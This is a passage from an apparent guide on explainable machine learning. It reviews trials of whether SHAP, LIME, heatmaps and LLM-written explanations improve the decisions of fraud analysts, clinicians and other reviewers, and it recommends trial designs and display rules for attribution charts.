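If the readable model performs clearly worse, it may be missing interactions between inputs. The developer can start with an additive model and add the most useful pairs one at a time until the improvement is within the noise. With 54 inputs there are 1,431 possible pairs, and some will look useful by luck, so the developer should choose pairs using cases that are not in the final test. The number of interactions in the complex model is a poor guide to how many pairs the readable model needs. Bordt and von Luxburg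 found that a random forest predicting income relied on interactions among many inputs at once, but a readable model might need only a few pairs to perform nearly as well.

The team should also test how many pairs people can cope with by asking reviewers to predict the model's score for ten new cases, as in the apartment experiments. If they cannot, the model is not readable for them, whatever its type. If every version they can read misses clearly more thefts than the team will accept, the team has a reason to use the complex model and should record both results next to its choice.

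## Measuring whether attributions improve reviewers' decisions

A team that keeps a complex model usually shows attributions to reviewers, hoping they will make better decisions. Attributions can be faithful and stable without helping, so the team has to compare the decisions reviewers make with and without them.

The comparison needs three groups of decisions, or arms. Reviewers see only the data about the case in one arm, the data and the score in another, and the data, the score and the attribution in the last. Guo and colleagues define the value of an explanation to real people as

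$$\Delta = B_{\text{data, score, attribution}} - B_{\text{data, score}}$$

where $B$ is the average quality of the decisions in an arm, such as the share that are correct.

Suppose analysts judge 70% of alerts correctly from the log alone, 80% when they also see the score, and still 80% when they see the chart as well. The chart does not improve their accuracy, but a trial without the second condition would show a ten-point improvement from "explained scores". *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports a similar pattern. Participants decided more accurately when they saw an AI prediction, and adding an explanation had no significant effect.

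### An early trial without the middle arm

*Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) tested a system that predicts dangerous drops in a patient's blood oxygen and shows which inputs raised or lowered the risk. The researchers replayed recorded operations to five anaesthesiologists, who estimated the risk for each patient. The doctors had only the patient's records for about half of the cases, and were also given the system's score and attributions for the rest.

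The results are areas under the ROC curve, which give the chance that a case with an oxygen drop received a higher risk estimate than a case without one. Random guessing would give an area of 0.50.

| Prediction | Records only | Records, score and attributions | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operation (198 cases) | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes of an operation (523 moments) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

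The doctors improved a great deal, but none of them saw the score without the attributions. A doctor who ignored the attributions and copied the score would have reached 0.83 before the operation, so the score alone could account for the entire gain. Lundberg and colleagues note that when the doctors moved away from the model's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) concludes that the trial provides no evidence about what the explanations added.

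The trial is good evidence that the whole system can help doctors predict these events in recordings. Lundberg and colleagues called for further trials during live operations. Nine years later, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) found that SHAP had become the dominant explanation method in the field and that the field still had no standard way to evaluate explanations.

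### Students judging alerts

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked 159 participants, mostly students, to decide whether a model's alerts were correct. Participants in both arms saw the model's score, so the SHAP chart was the only difference between the arms.

In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged ten people whom a model with five inputs had classified as earning more than $50,000 a year. The students judged each person without a SHAP chart and then again with one. Their accuracy was 0.59 without the chart and 0.61 with it.

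A difference can be non-significant because there were too few data. Weerts and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen limit. The test ruled out a difference larger than their limit of 0.05. The chart did not make the task easier either, as the students' average rating on a nine-point scale of mental effort was 4.81 with SHAP and 4.74 without it.

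This is strong evidence about those ten cases but weaker evidence about SHAP in general, because a model with only five inputs is already simple enough that a chart can add little. Some students may also have been reluctant to change an answer they had just given, which would hide any benefit from the charts.

The second experiment avoided the repeated answers and used 13 inputs. The 57 participants, mainly graduate and PhD students, judged whether a model was right that a pupil would pass mathematics. Each participant saw two sets of pupils, one with SHAP charts and one without, and the set with charts differed between two groups. Weerts and colleagues again found no significant effect, but this result is much less precise. When a chart neither matched nor contradicted people's intuitions, the odds of a correct answer were 1.13 times as high with SHAP as without, with a 95% interval from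 about 0.5 to 2.6, so a large benefit and a large harm are both still possible.

The charts did change what the participants thought about. Among written answers about one pupil, 2 of 20 mentioned absences when there was no chart, compared with 11 of 29 when the chart had a long bar for absences.

### Three fraud analysts in two trials

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) ran all three arms with professionals. Three fraud analysts reviewed real orders from an online retailer for which the deployed model's predictions were uncertain. The researchers selected the orders so that half were fraudulent. The explanations listed the six inputs with the largest attributions, calculated with SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, another method for tree models.

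| What the analysts saw | Orders | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

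Seeing the score as well as the data made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy by 11 points, to that of a coin toss. When they also saw an explanation, they regained between 5.5 and 8.7 of those points but were still less accurate than with the data alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described this gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues say it was not. They had planned the samples to detect differences of 15 points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of half that size.

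Amarasinghe and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the first trial, repeated it with the same three analysts and published the final version in 2024. They made the trial resemble the analysts' job more closely:

| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Main measure | Accuracy | Money lost |
| Possible decisions | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
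| Orders per arm | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Control explanations | None | Random inputs, and irrelevant inputs |

The irrelevant explanations listed facts such as the seconds in an order's timestamp. These two arms work like placebos in a drug trial. If analysts do just as well with random reasons as with SHAP, the content of the SHAP chart isn't helping them.

The researchers measured money lost as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have earned. With their cost estimates, the formula is

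$$\text{share lost} = \frac{0.8\,V_{\text{declined}} + 3\,V_{\text{missed}}}{4\,V_{\text{legitimate}}}$$

Here $V_{\text{declined}}$ is the value of the legitimate orders the analysts declined, $V_{\text{missed}}$ the value of the fraudulent orders they approved, and $V_{\text{legitimate}}$ the value of all legitimate orders. A legitimate order counts for four times its value because the retailer expects later purchases worth three times as much as the order. Declining one costs 0.8 times its value (0.5 + 0.1 × 3), because the retailer has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later purchases. A missed fraud costs three times its value in lost goods, fees and longer-term damage.

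This measure matters because accuracy is a poor guide when fraud is uncommon. An analyst who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any arm of the trial. If fraudulent and legitimate orders had the same average value, that policy would lose about 13% of the revenue, more than the analysts lost in any arm:

| What the analysts saw | Money lost | Average time | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated |
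|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| With random reasons | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant reasons | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

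The score made the analysts faster and more accurate, although it did not significantly reduce the money lost. No explanation significantly improved any measure of correct decisions over the score alone, and random explanations did about as well as real ones. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower.

The times include ten minutes for every escalated order. Without that allowance, the score saved about 6 seconds per order instead of 28, and SHAP added about 10 seconds instead of 16.

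The analysts nevertheless felt more sure with explanations. They were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone, 24% with the score, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increases over the score alone were significant for LIME and TreeInterpreter but not for SHAP. The analysts also rated the random and irrelevant reasons far lower as information, but this did not change how well they decided.

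The order of the arms weakens some of these comparisons. The analysts worked with the data alone first, then with the score, then with the explanations, starting with SHAP and ending with the random and irrelevant reasons. Practice may explain part of the score's apparent benefit, and unfamiliarity with explanations may explain some of the extra time the analysts took with SHAP. Practice could also explain part of the rise in confidence, but not the low ratings of the random reasons.

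The trial also does not show that explanations are harmless. The analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and 38% to 41% with the real explanations. Each arm had only about 75 fraudulent orders, so the gap could be due to chance, but it could also reflect a real loss of vigilance.

### Why the two trials disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to the experimental design. Analysts who expect about 15% of orders to be fraudulent may do badly on a sample where 50% are. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Analysts using LIME had the highest accuracy of any arm but lost the most money.

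The difference in fraud rates does not explain the trials' disagreement if the analysts' error rates are held fixed. If half the orders in the later trial had been fraudulent, its analysts would still have been more accurate with the score alone (about 69%) than with SHAP (about 64%). At a fraud rate of 15%, analysts in the earlier trial would still have been more accurate with SHAP (about 79%) than with the score alone (about 72%).

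The analysts' performance with the score alone changed most between the trials. In the earlier trial, seeing the score led them to catch less fraud and decline more legitimate customers. In the later one, they caught about as much fraud as before and declined fewer legitimate customers. Their expectations, their experience of the first trial and chance could all have contributed, but the researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can separate these causes. The later trial deserves more weight because it is larger and closer to the real job. But the result it overturned was already weak, because the apparent benefit of explanations depended on 200 unusually poor decisions with the score alone.

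### Eight kinds of SHAP chart

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested their eight SHAP variants with 37 participants, who made 3,735 reviews across five data sets on health, credit, income and fraud. Five participants were professional fraud analysts. Each participant saw different variants in random order without knowing which was which, and reviewed some cases without an explanation. The researchers used a statistical model to separate the effect of the chart from the effects of case difficulty and reviewer experience.

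The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and 1.58 means the odds are 58% higher. The ratios for correct decisions and higher confidence compare each variant with no explanation, while those for clarity compare it with the average explanation.

| Reference | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Fixed, average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
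| Uniform | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Search counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No variant reliably improved accuracy. The conditional reference raised confidence the most, with an odds ratio of 1.58. That would, for example, raise the share of cases in which reviewers felt strongly confident from 30% without a chart to about 40%. The marginal reference, which most SHAP charts use, had an effect on confidence too small to distinguish from chance.

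The estimates for single variants are rough. For the marginal reference, the odds ratio for a correct decision with a chart versus without one could be between about 0.5 and 1.1. If reviewers were right 70% of the time without a chart, they could be right 55% to 72% of the time with one. Given the trial's results, a large benefit from these charts is unlikely, but considerable harm is possible.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that confidence without better decisions risks over-reliance. Reviewers' accuracy fell steeply as the model's score moved further from the truth, while their confidence fell only slightly. We would expect this if reviewers follow wrong scores, although some cases may simply mislead both the model and the reviewer.

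None of the offline quality measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence among reviewers. Reviewers tended to be less confident when charts concentrated the attribution on a few inputs, contrary to the common assumption that shorter explanations are easier to use. The filtered conditional and zero references scored best on the insertion and deletion tests, but reviewers gave their charts the two worst ratings for clarity. A team therefore cannot use these tests to choose the chart that will help its staff most.

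### Trials in which explanations helped

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested heatmaps with experts doing realistic work. Siemens factory workers inspected pictures of electronic products for defects, and radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Everyone saw the model's score, and about half, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap marking the areas that most influenced it. Those who saw the heatmap had clearly higher balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of healthy cases and the share of faulty cases that people judge correctly.

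| | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed correct predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers became better both at following the model and at overruling it, and took no longer. A heatmap marks a place on the product where a worker can look for a missing part. This is as easy to check as the drawn path in Fok and Weld's maze example, and easier to check than a long bar for a billing address.

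The radiologists' results are less reassuring because the radiologists followed the model more often when it was right but overruled it less often when it was wrong. The net effect was positive because the model was usually right. Fok and Weld raise this problem about studies in which explanations improved decisions but did not make people more accurate than the model. The explanations may have helped people judge the model's advice, or only persuaded them to accept more of it.

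Senoner and colleagues did not compare real heatmaps with random ones, and other work shows why that comparison is useful. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. LIME highlights raised accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with no explanation, and highlights on random words raised it by 7. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from highlighting of any kind. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) also found that the quality of explanations had little effect on accuracy when people estimated ages from photographs.

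Reviewers' time may be better spent giving their own judgement before they see any advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people who saw AI advice with explanations. Combining independent human and AI judgements was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. In a study of expert dermatologists, explanations added nothing to the advice, while the combined judgements gained 3 percentage points.

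### What short trials leave open

The fraud trials relied on three analysts because the company had no others with the right experience. Their results describe those three people well but provide little evidence of how other analysts would differ. The larger trial by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had only five professionals, and most of its data sets were outside their field.

Participants' mistakes did not affect customers. One fraud analyst told Amarasinghe and colleagues that the experiment was less stressful than real work because there were far fewer orders to review in the time available. Some analysts also checked the explanations more carefully than they might have on the job, which could have made reviewing with explanations look slower than it would be in practice.

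All these trials were short. The analysts said they get regular feedback on their mistakes at work, which could teach them when a chart is worth reading. One stopped using explanations that made no sense, while another checked every explanation and expected to get faster as trust grew. Longer use could therefore help reviewers in ways these trials missed, or it could lead them to accept familiar charts without looking at the case.

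### Running a trial before deployment

A team can start with a cheap pilot in which reviewers see the score but no chart. Guo and colleagues recommend this because it shows how much useful information in the file the reviewers are missing. If they already use nearly all of it, a chart can do little to improve their decisions, and the team can skip the full trial.

For the flagged sessions, the full trial would have four arms:

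- the log
- the log and the score
- the log, the score and the attribution
- the log, the score and a sham chart, which has the same design but shows randomly chosen inputs

The team should use closed cases, so that a sham chart cannot affect a real employee. Each analyst should work in every arm, in an order that varies between analysts. Each session should also appear in every arm, but no analyst should see the same session twice. A practice round with feedback would reduce the effect of learning during the trial.

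The sessions should be a random sample of the alerts analysts normally receive, including those the model got wrong. In the earlier example, about 8.3% of alerts were malicious, so the trial should have the same share. The team also needs to know reliably which alerts were malicious. If it assumes that every alert an analyst closed was innocent, a chart that helps people find missed thefts will appear to cause false accusations. Investigators who have not seen the charts should therefore re-examine a random sample of the closed alerts.

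The main measure should reflect the cost of each kind of mistake:

$$\text{cost per alert} = \frac{c_M M + c_W W + c_T T}{n}$$

$M$ is the number of missed thefts, $W$ the number of employees wrongly locked out, $T$ the hours of work, and $n$ the number of alerts. Each $c$ is the cost of one unit, and $c_W$ should include the harm to the employee. The team should set these costs before it sees any results, then repeat the calculation with other plausible values to see whether the ranking of the arms changes.

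To compare two arms on a share $p$, such as the share of thefts caught, each arm needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

cases, where $\delta$ is the smallest difference that matters. This gives an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5% significance level. If accuracy is about 80% and a change of five points matters, each arm needs about 1,000 alerts. Thefts are much rarer. If analysts catch about half of them and a change of ten points matters, each arm needs 400 thefts, or about 4,800 alerts. By the same formula, the 75 or so frauds in each arm of the later fraud trial were enough to detect only a difference of about 23 points.

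Reviewing 4,800 alerts in each of four arms would take 320 hours at one minute per alert. A smaller team could begin with the score-only and attribution arms, and add the sham chart only if the attribution seems to help. It could also add past thefts to the sample, but the analysts might then become more suspicious than they are in their normal work. A team that uses fewer cases should state the smallest effect its trial could have detected.

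The formula assumes that decisions are independent, but decisions by the same analyst or about the same session tend to be similar. The analysis should account for both kinds of similarity, as Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did. If the team wants to know how future staff will perform, adding more alerts cannot make up for having only three analysts.

The team should write down its decision rule in advance. A reasonable rule is to show the chart only if the trial shows that it lowers the cost per alert compared with both the score alone and the sham chart. Otherwise the chart should stay off the screen, because reading it takes time and may raise confidence for no good reason. Developers can still use attributions to look for faults in the model.

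The team should also count how often analysts followed the score when it was wrong, since this directly measures over-reliance. A chart that increases over-reliance is worth keeping only if it has a clear benefit elsewhere.

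## Presenting attributions without raising unearned confidence

Some explanations made the fraud reviewers more confident in their decisions without making those decisions better. Experiments in medicine, policing and security suggest that much of this confidence depends on how an explanation is worded and when it appears, both of which a team can change without changing the model.

### Explanations in the reader's professional language

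*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) measured how far doctors move towards a system's advice. The 63 surgeons and physicians had all prescribed blood products before operations. For each invented patient, they made a decision, saw the system's advice and decided again. The advice was a result alone, a result with a SHAP chart, or a result with the chart and a clinical explanation. Each doctor saw six patients in each format, and the order of the formats varied.

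The study's measure was the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final decision} - \text{first decision}}{\text{advice} - \text{first decision}}$$

A doctor who plans 2 units of blood, sees a recommendation of 6 and settles on 4 has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means full adoption. These are the averages:

| | Doctors | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
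|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Faculty | 11 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 9 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 43 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Faculty, the most senior group, gave the least weight to the result without an explanation, and adding explanations changed their weighting the most. In surgical departments the weights barely rose (0.48, 0.50 and 0.58), and chance could explain the difference. Doctors' average agreement that they "felt very confident using the system" also rose, from 2.75 to 3.30 to 3.49 out of 5.

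The weight of advice measures how far a doctor moves toward the advice, whether or not the move improves the decision. If the patient needed only 2 units, the doctor who moved from 2 to 4 made a worse decision and still has a weight of 0.5. The clinical explanation may have contained good reasons to move further, but the weight of advice can't show whether the reasons were good or only persuasive.

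### Fluent and vague wording

Fluent text is most persuasive to people who cannot check it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public whether photographs showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Each participant judged 12 photographs with and without an AI tool, which was right about ten of them and wrong about two. The tool gave some participants only its answer and a confidence figure. Others also saw a heatmap, similar pictures or a text by the language model GPT-4V. The table shows how the tool changed their accuracy, in percentage points:

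| What participants saw | Tool right | Tool wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation did better overall because the tool was usually right. If these gains and losses stayed the same at other error rates, the explanation would do worse than the answer alone once the tool was wrong in more than about 42% of cases. Alerts for rare events are wrong far more often than that, as in the base-rate example.

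The texts rarely mentioned signs that were absent from the picture, and more often cited ambiguous criteria that only partly fit it. For one harmless mole, the text supported the wrong answer, melanoma, with the statement "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. A vague statement is hard to refute because it fits many cases.

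Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong suggestions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever the explanation, which the researchers attribute to the physicians' medical experience. But without the tool, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong suggestions could not have lowered their accuracy much. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence for the role of experience. The students were more likely than the physicians to be right only when the tool was right.

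The bare answer raised the physicians' accuracy by 25.8 points and the written explanation raised it by 17.7, although this gap could be due to chance. With the written explanation, the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without the tool (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08), which counts against banning written explanations outright.

Even neutrally worded explanations can make people rely on a model more without making their decisions more accurate. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, showed 320 people a language model's predictions about incomes and school results. One group saw only the predictions, and the others also read neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanations. Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. People followed the model more often with neutral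 explanations than with none, and much of the increase seems to have come from following wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, and people who read them took longer to decide.

People may also prefer text to charts. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with a simpler method that removes one input at a time. Members of the public and medical students found the simpler method easier to understand and trusted it more. Once the researchers took format into account, only the text version of the simpler method still beat the SHAP chart.

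### Seeing the answer first

Xu and colleagues let some participants judge each picture before seeing the tool's answer and showed others the answer immediately. They called a participant deferential if the tool had also got right every picture that the participant got right. Among physicians who read written explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when the tool's answer came first. Among the public, it was 8.4 points higher on average, which could be due to chance.

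Final accuracy was about the same with either order, for both the public and the physicians. The label "deferential" is also crude. Members of the public saw only two wrong answers each, and someone who misjudged both pictures without any influence from the tool would count as deferential too.

In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, Xu says that for a less experienced user "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence". Treating an attribution chart this way is a mistake, because the chart adds no evidence about the person.

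*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) showed participants information in stages. They became more accurate after seeing the AI's prediction but not after then seeing its explanation, while their confidence rose over the stages. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation. An early judgement can therefore make a reviewer less likely to follow good advice as well as bad.

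Explanations do not always raise confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were about as confident with either of two kinds of explanation as with none. They were more confident when the AI's certainty was high.

### Agreement with what the reader already believed

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, asked 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public where to send a patrol in eight invented situations. In each one, participants read investigation notes, chose an area, saw a simulated AI assistant's choice and then made a final decision. The assistant was right in four of the eight. Its choice came with no explanation, a written one, a visual one, or both.

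One of the study's four measures was appropriate trust, which means following correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. No type of explanation improved any of the four measures among the public, and the officers' results showed no major differences. Officers who got both text and picture reported more trust (61, compared with 41 for the rest, on a scale from −100 to 100), but this is very weak evidence because there were only 12 officers across four groups.

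Half of the officers wrote that they had followed their own reasoning before looking at the assistant's recommendation. Several members of the public said they trusted the assistant more when it agreed with them. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to give more credit to whatever supports an existing view. Their interpretation is plausible, but it rests on written comments, since the experiment did not control whether an explanation matched a participant's belief. The researchers also decided themselves which areas counted as correct. The explanations may have contained nothing that could reveal a wrong choice, in which case no format could have helped.

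The same bias could affect the flagged session. An analyst who distrusts night logins will find a long bar for the night login reassuring. If the model learned from alerts that like-minded analysts had escalated, the agreement only reflects the team's own opinion.

### Reasoning that the reader can check

An explanation can draw attention away from the facts it is about. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding on. They liked the explanations, but neither their confidence nor how much advice they accepted changed significantly.

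The best evidence on the other side comes from a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. It gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans and a short description. One group worked without AI. GPT-4 gave the others either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who got the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

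Part of the 7.2-point advantage arose simply because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out steps (80% of cases) than when it did not (75%). A radiologist who copied every answer would therefore have gained 5 points. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the answers and explanations were correct. It disappeared when they kept only the cases in which all formats were equally right or wrong, though this also removed the cases in which AI support mattered most.

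Spitzer and colleagues think that the steps helped radiologists judge whether the AI was right. The pattern of following supports this only in part:

| How often radiologists followed the AI | Little or no explanation | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

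Radiologists were far better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis when shown the steps than when shown the list, but no better than when given almost no explanation. Errors in the steps also didn't lead them to reject a correct diagnosis, perhaps because they recognised it from the scan without relying on the steps.

Even so, there is good reason to expect reasoning of this kind to help where a bar chart does not, because a reader can check it. In one case, the reasoning was that a mass in a blind eye and masses in the liver meant a melanoma had spread. A radiologist can look for these masses in the scans, and knows whether such tumours spread to the liver. Similarly, one search can disprove the sentence "This laptop is not in the equipment register", whereas the bar "New device: 0.10" gives an analyst nothing comparable to look for.

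However, the reader must be able to do the checking. The texts about moles also named visible features, but most laypeople cannot tell whether a border is irregular enough to matter. Written steps may also differ from how the model reached its answer. That matters little to a radiologist checking a diagnosis, but a case file that states why a model flagged someone needs an explanation faithful to the model.

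Two studies outside medicine support direct links to evidence. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) added citations linking a chatbot's claims to the analysis behind them. With citations, participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than they did with no explanation. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with AI help. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between human and AI answers by 12%.

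### Four styles of explanation for security alerts

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared explanation styles with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each participant sorted 16 simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives, with four alerts in each style. The what-if style stated which change would have lowered an alert's priority, sometimes with sliders for trying the change. The combined style showed a confidence bar and, on request, a short text.

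| | Confidence bar | Text | What-if | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Changed their first judgement | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |
| Trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |

Participants read the texts fastest, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. The what-if style was more accurate than text but took the most effort. This fits the earlier argument for what-if queries.

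The results for each style come from 96 decisions, so by a rough calculation chance alone could produce a 12-point gap between two styles. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the last row "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation. A higher score means more trust, whether or not the system deserves it. No participant worked without AI, and none saw an attribution chart, so the study cannot show whether such charts would help.

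### What machine-written text drops and invents

Some systems pass the attributions to a language model, which turns them into a paragraph for the reviewer. Pratama and Tseng audited one such paragraph from their credit system. The applicant was 34, earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The credit model estimated a 94% risk of default.

| Input | Attribution | What the paragraph claimed |
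|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.33 | Nothing |
| Renting a home | +0.12 | Raises the risk |
| Venture loan | −0.07 | Raises the risk |
| Income | −0.06 | Raises the risk |
| Age | −0.01 | Raises the risk |

The language model's paragraph left out the largest contribution and reversed three others. It also named age, which was not among the four main factors the system had supplied. Those four factors were already incomplete, accounting on average for only 72% of an applicant's total attribution. They also came from an average of SHAP and LIME, which ranked the inputs differently.

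Pratama and Tseng suspect that the language model's expectations about credit overrode the numbers. They stress that one case cannot show how often this happens, and their language model was very small. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, supply the missing rates. Five language models each explained 400 unfavourable predictions about borrowers, employees, pupils and law school applicants, using the three largest SHAP values for each person:

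| Language model | Input values correct | Directions correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Each text covers three inputs, so if the errors were independent, about 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's texts and 64% of GPT-4o mini's would give the wrong direction for at least one input.

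In 86% of the cases where the text got the direction of a feature's effect wrong, it presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". For example, two of the language models generated text telling pupils who had never failed a class that their record showed past difficulties. A reviewer is unlikely to catch such an error by reading the text, because the false reason is the one most people would expect.

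The errors can also affect some groups more than others. In the employee data, one to five years of experience always counted in the person's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so the text gave the right direction for the most important input for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. The two most faithful language models showed no such gaps in accuracy.

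Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks on the text before anyone sees it. The text must name only factors from the supplied list, match the attribution's direction for each, and include the largest factor. If a check fails, the system should use a fixed template instead. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a similar check of order, direction and value, which sends errors back for correction. These checks need software to extract the claims from the text, and that software can make mistakes. Van den Bulck and colleagues used another language model for the extraction and found its output fully correct for 94 of 100 texts.

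A text can pass all these checks and still mislead, because its writers usually want to explain cause and effect, which attributions do not show. For example, GPT-4o mini generated text telling some pupils that their poor health could affect their schoolwork, although the prompt stated that the prediction had not used health.

### Rules for the screen

The evidence for the following rules varies, and none of the experiments tested them together on an attribution chart for one case.

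| Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Ask for the reviewer's judgement before showing the score | Tested, with mixed results |
| Link each reason to the original record | Tested on chatbot claims and question answering |
| Let the reviewer change an input and see the new score | Tested in one small security study |
| Check machine-written text against the attributions | Tested for finding errors, but not for its effect on reviewers |
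| Show how often past flags were wrong, beside the bars | Only reasonable |
| Show the reference and how much the bars vary | Only reasonable |
| Use no causal verbs about the person | Only reasonable |

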